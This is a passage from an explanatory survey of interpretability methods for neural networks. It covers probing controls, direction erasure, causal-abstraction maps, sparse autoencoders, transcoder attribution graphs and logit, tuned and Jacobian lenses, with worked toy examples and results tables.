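Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the shortcuts a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will lead to the right answer. Copying works more often from early positions in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls,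 by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Position therefore can't fully explain the probes' scores, but this result, like any probing result, doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probes found.

### Erasing a direction

Unlike the removal of a whole layer, erasure aims to take away one property and leave the others. If v has length 1, the usual formula is

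h′ = h − (h·v)v

The number h·v measures how far the activation extends along v, and the formula subtracts that much. Mathematicians call this projecting out the direction. In the rotated detector, a photograph with both ears and whiskers has the activation (1.366, 0.366). With v = (0.5, 0.866), h·v is 1 and h′ is (0.866, −0.5), which is the activation for ears alone. The score drops from 2 to 1, and the network no longer outputs "cat".

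The method works here because the layer stores whiskers only once. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a small example of how it can fail when a property is stored twice. Suppose a layer stores a property y, either 0 or 1, in two units, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first. Projecting out the probe's direction gives h′ = (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new probe trained on h′ can read y from the second unit just as accurately.

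The network fails if its later layers read the first copy, but nothing changes if they read the second. The layer still holds y in both cases, so neither result shows whether the network needs y. A probe that weighted the two units equally would have erased both copies, but researchers cannot count on a probe to include every copy in a real layer.

One solution, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020 as iterative nullspace projection, is to train a probe, project out its direction, and repeat on what remains until no linear probe does better than guessing. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues used this method in amnesic probing, which erases a property and measures how the model's output changes. Removing many directions can harm a model whatever they contain, so a fair comparison also measures the effect of separately removing the same number of random directions.

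### Refitting the probe

Jiang compared the two kinds of erasure on tasks where the correct value is known at every step. In the parity task, a network reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports after each digit whether the number of 1s so far is odd. In the bracket task, it reports how many brackets are currently open, up to ten. In the third task, it tracks the order of three objects through a series of rearrangements.

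Most of the networks were small, with four layers of 128 units. They included a transformer, two versions of Mamba (a design that updates a running state as it reads), and two older recurrent designs, LSTM and GRU. Jiang trained each design four times on each task, for a total of 60 networks. Jiang also fine-tuned the pretrained language models Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M on parity and brackets, and Pythia-410M on brackets only.

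Projecting out one direction removed almost no information. On the bracket task, a probe on the small transformer's first layer had an accuracy of 1.000, and so did a new probe trained after the erasure. On parity, probe accuracy in the last layer of the small Mamba network went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. Probes also recovered when Jiang removed all the directions the original probe used to tell the possible values apart.

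On the bracket task, removing one direction reduced the network's accuracy by close to a third, although a new probe could still read the depth perfectly. On the other two tasks, it reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%, which researchers might have taken as a sign that the networks did not use the property.

Repeated erasure reversed that conclusion. The table gives the loss as a share of the network's advantage over guessing, so a loss of 1 means the network did no better than guessing.

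| Task | Network | Directions removed | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | Small transformer | 32 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Parity | Small Mamba-2 | 66 on average | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Rearrangements | Small transformer | 96 on average | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Parity | Pythia-160M | up to 256 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Parity | Mamba-130M | up to 256 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

For Mamba-130M on parity, removing a single direction reduced performance by only 0.02%. That direction accounted for no more of the layer's variation than a random one, so removing it could hardly have had an effect.

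*Refit the Probe* also found that the layer where a property is easiest to read need not be the one where removing a direction does the most damage. For Pythia-160M on brackets, the probe was most accurate in layer 11, at 98.8%, but removing its direction did the most damage in layer 7, where accuracy fell by 30 percentage points. For Mamba-130M, the probe was most accurate in layer 23, where removing its direction lowered accuracy by less than one point. The largest loss was 46 points, in layer 19. These losses varied by about 20 points between training runs, but the order of the layers fits Huang and Chang's finding that a probe worked best in layers where changing the activation had no effect.

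The study is a preprint by a single author, and most of its networks are small. The largest that Jiang tested layer by layer has 410 million weights, though one other check used a model with 1.4 billion. Erasure in the pretrained models was also mostly incomplete. Only 4 of 16 cases reached the level of guessing before Jiang's limit of 256 directions, so complete erasure might have caused larger losses. On brackets, removing random directions from Pythia-160M caused a loss of 0.42, which makes the effect of erasure there hard to judge.

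Parity is also an unusually favourable test. The erased property is the answer itself, and Jiang erased it from the last layer in most of the small networks. A large loss is less surprising there than it would be after erasing whiskers from a middle layer.

Finally, the procedure removes only what a linear probe can find. In one small Mamba network, erasing 23 directions lowered a new probe's accuracy on parity to 51.4%, where guessing gives 50%, yet the network still solved the task as well as before. It may have used information in a form that linear probes cannot read. These limits apply mainly to the claim that the networks need the erased properties. The finding that one projection leaves the information behind is much firmer, because a new probe can still find that information afterward. Other researchers can check this in their own models by training one more probe.

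### Interventions that work for the wrong reason

Researchers also test a direction by copying. They run the network on two inputs and replace the part of one activation that lies along v with the corresponding part of the other:

h_new = h_base + ((h_source − h_base)·v)v

If editing a layer's activations along a direction v changes the output as though the property had changed, researchers may conclude that the network stores and uses the property along v. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this conclusion can be wrong.

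Suppose the original cat detector has two extra units. Unit p is 1 when there are whiskers, but no later layer uses it. Unit q is 0 for every photograph, but changing it could change the output, because the network outputs "cat" when e + w + 2q exceeds 1.5. An experimenter who studies only p and q might test the direction halfway between them, v = (0.707, 0.707).

The base photograph shows only ears, so p and q are (0, 0) and the score is 1. The source photograph shows whiskers, so its values are (1, 0). Copying along v changes the base values to (0.5, 0.5), which raises the score to 2, and the network outputs "cat". The score rose because q changed, while p only distinguished the photographs. The unit the network uses for whiskers, w, stayed at 0, so v is not the whisker feature, although the changed output makes it look like one. Makelov and colleagues call such a route through q a dormant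 parallel pathway.

Further tests can expose this error. Copying p alone has no effect because no later layer uses it, and copying q alone has no effect because it is 0 in both photographs. Copying both units in full gives (1, 0), which also has no effect. Only the mixture works, because it gives q a value that never occurs in normal use.

Makelov and colleagues argue that this kind of experiment needs additional evidence, but they do not reject it. Wu and colleagues defend more of its results in a reply, which Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Parasite Features*. A genuine feature may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so an intervention that involves such directions is not necessarily misleading.

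### How powerful a decoder may be

The outcome of all these tests depends on how complicated a map the researcher allows between the activation and the property. A powerful enough decoder could find whiskers in the raw pixels. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) argues that interventions have the same problem, even though they test what the network does.

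Causal abstraction is a way of testing whether a network follows a proposed algorithm, such as "detect ears, detect whiskers, then require both". Researchers train a reversible map that turns a layer's activation into new coordinates and assigns some of them to each step of the algorithm. They then copy the whisker coordinates from one photograph's run into another's, convert the result back into an activation, and let the network finish. They measure how often the output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

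Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that if the map can be any reversible function, a perfect match exists between any algorithm and any network that solve the same task. The proof's main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that each layer can lead to every possible output. Roughly, an unrestricted map can then recover the exact input from the activation, compute the algorithm's answer after a swap, and select an activation that produces this answer. The map would be doing the computation that the researchers attribute to the network. This concern is greater for decoders that answer in sentences, because they are far more complex than a linear probe.

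Their experiments also included networks that cannot do the task, which the theorem does not cover. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. A flexible map perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to Pythia models with random weights. In Pythia-410M, which began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, the most flexible map was almost perfect at every stage of training. A linear map matched poorly at first and improved roughly as the model did.

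One reply is that, in the same experiments, the map had low accuracy on names that were not in its training data. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists for a known set of inputs, but not that researchers can learn one from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues themselves conclude that generalisation should play a crucial role in such tests.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) develop this reply in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements any algorithm for which a suitable map exists, because the map lets researchers control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they argue that an explanation should also predict what happens in new cases. For example, if a network compares two faces using an intermediate step that means "same", that step should also work for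 two arrows.

On one account, a part of the network represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the part can misrepresent the property. A whisker feature would meet the last condition if blades of grass could activate it and so cause the network to detect a cat where there is none.

Another reply is to allow only linear maps. This is partly justified because a layer begins by computing weighted sums, so it can easily use information that a linear decoder can extract. Geiger and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that uses a variable stored in non-linear form, although small recurrent networks can do so. Sutter, Minder and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to expect linear storage, and see no principled way to choose a map otherwise.

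Linear maps can still produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a linear map on Pythia-1B that made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. English has no such rule for the model to learn. The map joined a direction that separates "man" from "woman" to an unrelated one that changes the verb. Unlike the dormant unit q, the verb direction can be active in normal use.

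The second example is harder to spot because the proposed feature is plausible. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it might represent whether the last digits produce a carry. If it does, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. A linear map with only slightly more freedom than a rotation reliably made such changes, but the direction that separated sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the one that changed the answer by 10. Whether the subject of an English sentence is singular or plural is a genuine feature, and there the two corresponding directions were not at right angles. Singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

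Sutter, Yao and colleagues also projected out the two dimensions that their map had used for the carry. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. By Jiang's argument, this shows only that the model can do without those two dimensions. It may still need the carry and hold it in other directions.

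## Sparse autoencoders: splitting a layer into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of directions from a layer's activations and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. Unlike a probe, it needs no labels. Researchers then try to work out what each direction stands for. The method has found readable directions in layers whose units are hard to read, including curve detectors that earlier studies of InceptionV1 had missed. But it leaves part of each activation unexplained, and a second training run produces a substantially different list. Simpler methods are also usually better at detecting a known property.

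### Encoder, decoder and loss

Suppose x is the activation of a layer with n units. The encoder, which is the first half of the autoencoder, turns it into a longer list z of m numbers:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

The decoder uses these numbers as the strengths of m learned directions d₁ to dₘ, and adds a constant c:

x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Researchers call the entries of z latents. Many papers call them features, although a latent need not match anything the network represents. z usually has many times more entries than the activation. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) give 16, 32 and 64 times as typical, and they trained 73,728 latents on a 2,304-dimensional layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B. The ReLU prevents negative strengths, so a latent can add its direction or stay at zero, but it can't subtract its direction.

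Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to make this loss small, on average over many activations:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty. Raising λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. Most training methods also fix the length of each direction at 1. Otherwise training could lower the penalty without making the code any sparser, by shrinking every latent and lengthening its direction to match.

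The penalty makes reconstructions slightly too weak. If a single latent z has to reconstruct a feature of strength 1, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2 rather than at z = 1. TopK autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest latents for each activation. BatchTopK autoencoders instead limit the average number of active latents per activation to k across a batch, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU autoencoders set a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

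### Three features from two units

In the earlier example of superposition, two units store whiskers, headlights and sails along directions 120 degrees apart. The autoencoder receives only pairs of numbers: (1, 0) for a picture with whiskers, (−0.5, 0.866) for headlights and (−0.5, −0.866) for sails. The data does not specify the number of features.

One list of directions that would rebuild these pictures perfectly consists of the two axes and their negatives. Another consists of the three true directions. The reconstruction error is zero for both, so only the penalty distinguishes them:

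| Picture | Sum of latents, axes and their negatives | Sum of latents, true directions |
|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | 1 | 1 |
| Headlights | 0.5 + 0.866 = 1.366 | 1 |
| Sails | 0.5 + 0.866 = 1.366 | 1 |

The true directions give the lower loss, so training can find them without labels. The same arithmetic would apply if the three features were ears, whiskers and car fronts.

Pictures with two features are harder to reconstruct. If the encoder's weights equal the true directions, a picture with both whiskers and headlights produces a half-strength reading for each, as before. The reconstruction is then (0.25, 0.433), exactly half of the activation, and the other half remains as error.

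### Naming a latent and testing it

Training produces latents that have numbers but no names. Korznikov and colleagues named them with a method commonly used for language models. For each latent, they collected up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly and asked a language model for a short description. They then gave a second language model the description and 100 other passages, half of which activated the latent, and asked it to predict which ones did. The latent's interpretability score is the share of passages the second model classified correctly, and guessing would give 50%.

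A good score shows that the description predicts when the latent is active, but not that the network uses the direction. To test that, researchers steer the network by setting a latent to a chosen value α and letting the later layers run. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the usual procedure, which changes the latent, decodes the result, and adds back the original reconstruction error. Because the decoder is linear, all this amounts to

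x_new = x + (α − zⱼ)dⱼ

For the picture with only whiskers, setting the headlights latent to 1 gives (0.5, 0.866), the activation for both features. Removing a feature can work less well. In the picture with both, setting the whiskers latent from 0.5 to 0 gives (0, 0.866) instead of (−0.5, 0.866), because that latent had captured only half of the whiskers feature. Like copying along a direction, steering can change the output by a route that the network does not normally use.

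### The missing curve detectors

InceptionV1 is a natural test for the method because Olah and colleagues had already described both its readable curve detectors and its polysemantic units. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained autoencoders on the network's first five layers, with two to eight times as many latents as units. She looked at images from ten levels of activation to avoid judging a latent only by its strongest examples.

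The known curve detectors in layer mixed3b did not cover some orientations. Gorton showed the network artificial curves of many orientations and radii. Some latents closely matched the known units, and others detected curves at several of the missing orientations. The network had already represented those curves across units that nobody had recognised as curve detectors.

Other latents separated the meanings of mixed units. One unit in mixed3b responds to boundaries, and more strongly when one side has fur. The autoencoder split it into a latent for boundaries in general and another for boundaries with fur. A "double curve" unit, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, split into two single-curve latents and a remaining double-curve latent. Gorton suspected that the double-curve latent was a failure of the autoencoder. When she trained new autoencoders with a stronger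 sparsity penalty, that latent became weaker and the single-curve ones stronger, as expected if she was right.

Gorton calls her paper a very early report and presents examples rather than a systematic count. The paper does not cover the later layer that contains the unit for cat faces and car fronts. She did not remove the new latents' directions to test whether the network's answers depend on them.

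### From small language models to large ones

Most work on sparse autoencoders concerns language models. In 2023, groups led by Trenton Bricken and Hoagy Cunningham applied them to small transformers and found latents for things like DNA sequences and legal terminology. In 2024, other researchers scaled the method up to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large public collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. Anthropic also let the public try Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model steered with a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge (Willison 2025).

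Examples like these raised the hope that researchers could list every feature in a model. The examples did not show how the model produces one feature from another.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A transcoder has the same parts as a sparse autoencoder but a different target. It takes the input of the small layered network inside a transformer block and learns to predict that network's output using only a few active latents. It can therefore replace the network, which turns a computation over mixed units into a sum of separate contributions.

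Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all the small layered networks of an 18-layer language model in this way. Their cross-layer transcoder has latents that read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the outputs of that layer and every later one. For a given prompt, the researchers also freeze the attention patterns and the model's internal rescaling at the values they had in the original model. As rakaar, in *Paper of the Day*, explains, this makes all the interactions between latents linear. If latent i writes the direction dᵢ into the residual stream, and latent j reads the stream with encoder weights wⱼ, then in the simplest case

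direct effect of i on j = zᵢ(dᵢ·wⱼ)

For example, if a latent has strength 2 and the dot product of its direction with another latent's weights is 0.3, it adds 0.6 to that latent's input. An attribution graph collects these effects for one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active latents and the scores of possible next tokens, plus error nodes for what the transcoder failed to reproduce. Researchers remove weak connections, group latents with similar meanings, and check the result by changing latents in the original model.

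Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model completed a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Although the model writes one token at a time, the graph suggested that it chose a rhyme before starting the second line. At the line break, latents for the sound of "grab it" contributed to latents for possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit", which in turn contributed to how the second line ended. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" latents at the line break, the model tended to end the line with "habit" instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, later used a different method and found signs of the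 same plan in Claude Opus 4.6.

The couplet is one of the successes, but Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also leave out part of the computation by design. Because they freeze the attention patterns, they can show what attention moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to the first token.

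Even a graph that predicts the output correctly can misrepresent how the model computes it. *Cross Layer Transcoders are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the method on a toy model whose steps were known. The transcoder represented multi-step computations as sums of single-step ones, and the usual sparsity penalties encouraged this. In a cat detector, for instance, one early latent for the edges of a whole cat face could write "cat" directly into a late layer. The output would be correct with fewer active latents, but the graph would omit the intermediate features for ears and whiskers. The post also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where transcoders with and without cross-layer connections sometimes implied very different explanations of the same behaviour.

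### What the reconstruction leaves out

The error that steering adds back and attribution graphs place in separate nodes contains information that affects the model's predictions. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the paper by Ameisen and colleagues, reports that even the largest replacement model chose the same most likely next token as the original on only 50% of prompts. On the other half, the original model's choice depended on something the transcoder had failed to capture.

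Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported more direct evidence in March 2025. They trained linear probes to detect harmful requests, once on the residual stream of a Gemma 2 model and once on an autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The probes trained on the reconstruction did significantly worse on new kinds of request, so the autoencoder had discarded information about harmful intent that was present in the layer.

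Even a small reconstruction error would not prove that an autoencoder had found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with artificial activations in 100 dimensions, built from 3,200 known directions, of which about 20 were active at a time. They trained four kinds of autoencoder with the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the four kinds explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the true directions. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200, while the fourth kind, TopK, found 99.9%.

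In real networks, some features are far more common than others. With such a mixture, all four kinds of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the directions and the others found 7 to 9%, almost all of them belonging to the most common features. This test may be harder than real activations because, with 20 features active in 100 dimensions, the interference on any one feature typically adds up to about 0.45 of a feature's normal strength. But the test was also made easier by using features that were independent of one another, unlike those in real networks.

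Korznikov and colleagues then tested how much the learned directions contribute to the usual test scores. They compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which part of the autoencoder kept its random starting values, using real activations from Gemma-2-2B. The table shows the variance explained by JumpReLU autoencoders and the scores of BatchTopK autoencoders on a causal test. In that test, changing latents should change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language.

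| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions kept near their random start | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Directions fixed at their random start | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder weights fixed at their random start | 0.60 | 0.63 |

BatchTopK autoencoders kept near their random start scored almost as high on interpretability as fully trained ones (0.88 versus 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on current tests do not show that an autoencoder has found the network's features.

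The near-equal results are less damaging than they sound, because these autoencoders could still learn a good deal. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, but it could do that and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that start. The versions with completely fixed directions reconstructed the activations much less well. Their causal editing scores were also lower, but still high enough to show that a large list of random directions can look partly successful.

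### Different lists from different runs

If a layer had one correct list of features and the method found it, two training runs should give the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired each latent of one autoencoder with a latent of the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and its direction each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

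Autoencoders for Pythia-160M with 32,768 latents shared 42% of them, while those for Llama 3 8B with 131,072 latents shared only 30%. Even among nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in the other eight.

Many unshared latents were unreadable, but some were as clear as the shared ones. A latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases had an interpretability score of 0.865, yet its closest match in the other run responded to fragments of longer words. Someone who trained only the second autoencoder would not have known that the Supreme Court latent was missing.

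The instability depends on the design. Autoencoders with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty agreed with each other more than TopK ones did, and earlier studies of small ReLU autoencoders for GPT-2 found that over 90% of latents were shared. Longer training also increased the overlap, but longer lists of latents reduced it. TopK recovered known directions best in the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, but it was less consistent than the ReLU design on real activations.

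Different lists of latents can still describe the same structure. If a model stores the days of the week on a circle, one training run might learn directions that point at the days and another might learn directions that point between them, and both could reconstruct the circle fairly well. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a list of latents is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete inventory of what the model uses.

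### Latents that split and absorb

The length of the list affects what the latents mean. A latent in a short list may split into several more specific ones in a longer list, so "dog" might become one latent per breed. A single latent can also be divided further. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the directions learned by the first. It split the direction for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They found no list length that gives the basic units, and suggest choosing a length to suit the task.

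Absorption is harder to notice. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a general latent for words that start with L and a specific one for "lion". When the text contains "lion", the general latent may stay at zero even though its description applies, because the specific latent also encodes that the word starts with L.

The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Suppose a layer stores ears as (1, 0) and whiskers as (0, 1), and most pictures with one feature also have the other. If each feature has its own latent, a cat face with both needs two latents at strength 1, for a total of 2. A third latent with direction (0.707, 0.707) can reconstruct the same activation by itself at strength 1.41. The loss is lowest if this latent is used for cat faces with both features and the other two are used only for pictures with a single feature. The "whiskers" latent then stays inactive for nearly every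 cat, even though the cats have whiskers and the layer stores them. A researcher who saw only the pictures that activate this latent would still call it a whisker detector.

More data would not remove this problem, because the misleading list has a lower loss than the correct one. Smith and colleagues consider Matryoshka autoencoders, which train short and long lists together, a promising remedy for absorption. But in the artificial test with rare and common features, they found no more of the true directions than most other designs did.

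### Comparisons with simple methods

If an autoencoder isolates the features that matter, its latents should be good at detecting concepts and at steering the model's output. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses on two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts for each of four layers. The concepts came from existing descriptions of autoencoder latents, and a language model wrote texts with and without each concept.

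One of the rival methods was very simple. It averages the activations of the texts with the concept, averages those without it, and uses the difference as the direction:

v = mean(with concept) − mean(without concept)

In the table, detection is the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so random guessing gives 0.5. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines ratings of how well an answer includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is.

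| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Asking the model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not tested |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Better feature selection brought the autoencoder close to the best detectors, so much of its poor detection score came from unreliable descriptions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic labelling partly caused the poor score. Better selection did not improve steering. The detection test was also not very demanding, since a method that only counted words did well.

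Smith and colleagues chose a task where they thought autoencoders might have an advantage. A probe that uses every dimension of a layer can pick up accidental patterns in its training data, and one that uses a few meaningful latents might generalise better. They trained detectors of harmful requests on some jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply) and tested them on other jailbreaks.

The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A single latent could not fit even the training examples. About 20 together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of this gap. The team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority because of these results and similar ones from other groups. They still expected the method to be useful for exploring puzzling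 behaviour.

Jørgensen and Hansen replied to the steering results in 2026. They suspected the labels were at fault and replaced them with tags that Stack Exchange users had given their own posts. For example, a latent received the tag "baseball" if it was often active in posts with that tag and rarely in others. With these labels, steering Gemma-2-9B on the tasks from *AxBench* scored close to LoRA, a light form of retraining that had scored about 0.6 for this model, but prompting still did better than steering.

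Jørgensen and Hansen's result shows that some latents work much better for steering than Wu and colleagues found. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept up to 50 of the best-matching pairs of latent and tag for each forum, while Wu and colleagues had to steer towards concepts drawn from existing descriptions. Someone who needs to control one particular property may find that none of the kept latents fits it well.

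### Discovering what nobody has labelled

Defenders of the method argue that such comparisons test it on the wrong task. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) accept that autoencoders may be less effective for acting on known concepts, but consider them especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. They say this distinction separates the negative results from the positive ones. For example, a probe trained to detect whiskers will do so more accurately than an autoencoder's whisker latent, but a researcher can train that probe only after thinking of whiskers.

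*BehaviorBox* (2025) is one such application. It trains an autoencoder on representations of words in context and the probabilities that different language models gave those words. It uses the resulting features to find specific kinds of text that one model predicts better than another, without choosing the kinds in advance.

Smith and colleagues had a similar success in their otherwise negative study. They used latents to discover that their harmful and harmless requests differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether a request ended in a bracket, and corrected the data before training the final probes. This probably helped the probes, which might otherwise have relied on the formatting.

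The defence also needs to be tested against simple methods, because they can make discoveries too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) first thought that autoencoders were better at finding accidental patterns and faulty data, but then got similar results without them. They report in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative.

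Sparse autoencoders can help researchers discover what a network represents, despite some of the method's faults. A latent that appears in only one training run can still suggest a real property, which a researcher can then label, probe and test by intervention. But because latents vary between runs, a missing latent proves little. If no latent stands for whiskers, the network may still represent them, and another run might find a latent that does.

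## Lenses: reading a layer as words the model may say

A lens is a fixed map that turns an intermediate activation of a language model into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The result is a ranked list of words. Researchers don't have to choose a property in advance, as they do with a probe, or name the features afterwards, as they do with a sparse autoencoder. The newest version, the Jacobian lens, can list the unspoken steps of a calculation in the right order. But a model can use a property whose name never appears in the list.

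### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A transformer has one readout vector for each token in its vocabulary. To predict the next token, it compares the final activation of the residual stream with each of these vectors. If u is the readout vector for a token, then

score = u·norm(h_final)

where norm rescales the activation to a standard size. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens, named after another word for such scores, applies the same formula to the activation h of an intermediate layer, as though the remaining layers did not exist.

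The logit lens works best near the end of the model, where only a few blocks remain and h is close to h_final. An earlier layer may store "whiskers" along a different direction from the one the readout uses, with later blocks converting it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) gives an example in which the model has to identify Mars to reach the answer "red". The logit lens listed "Mars" and then "red" in the later layers, but below layer 58 it listed fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The paper numbers layers from 0 to 100, so layer 58 is 58% of the way through the model.

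The tuned lens corrects for such differences. Belrose, Furman and colleagues presented it in the same paper as the deletion tests described earlier. The lens replaces h with Ah + b, and training adjusts the matrix A and the constant b for each layer until the resulting probabilities are close to the model's final ones. Of the three lenses, it is the best at predicting the model's output from a middle layer, but that output can differ from what the layer holds. On the Mars prompt, the tuned lens put "red" first from layer 38 onwards and pushed "Mars" down the list. Because the lens is trained to predict the final output, it learns to list "8" if activations that hold "spider" usually lead to that answer.

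Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens in the earliest layers comes almost entirely from its bias term b, which is the same for every input.

### Deriving the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, uses cause and effect instead of correlation. Suppose we change the activation h at position i by a small amount δ and let the later layers run. The final activation at position j, which is the same position or a later one, changes by approximately

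(∂h_final,j / ∂h_i) δ

The derivative in brackets is called a Jacobian. It is a table that gives the effect of each entry of h on each entry of the final activation. Because the later blocks are non-linear, this table differs from one text to another. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it over all positions i, all positions j from i onwards, and 1,000 passages of 128 tokens:

J = average of ∂h_final,j / ∂h_i

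The model's normal readout then gives the scores:

score = u·norm(Jh)

Each layer has its own J. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves h unchanged.

Suppose, for example, that an activation h has two entries. A middle layer stores "whiskers" in the first, but the readout vector for the word, u = (0, 1), uses only the second. If whiskers are present and h is (1, 0), the logit lens gives a score of 0. If the later blocks add, on average, 0.8 times the first entry to the second, then Jh is (1, 0.8), and the score before rescaling is 0.8.

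Averaging also removes effects that depend on the context. If the first entry raises the score of "seal" by 0.6 in half the passages and lowers it by 0.6 in the other half, the average effect is zero. The average keeps only an activation's general tendency to make the model say a word, now or later.

Each token also has its own direction in the layer, v = Jᵀu, which is (0.8, 1) in the example. As *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains, a small step along v raises that token's score more, on average across contexts, than an equal step in any other direction. Researchers can therefore use these directions to change an activation as well as to read it.

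To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues used six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate step that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens ranked these steps highest on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens did worst. At predicting the next token, however, the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three through most of the model, which fits its different purpose. Averaging over only ten passages was enough for the Jacobian lens to beat the other two at finding the intermediate steps.

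### Swapping one word for another

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was at the top of the lens's list just before the answer, and the model answered "Soccer". The researchers then swapped how far the activation extended along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions. For instance, an activation that extended 3 units along "Soccer" and 0.2 along "Rugby" would now extend 0.2 along "Soccer" and 3 along "Rugby", with everything else unchanged. After the swap, the model answered "Rugby".

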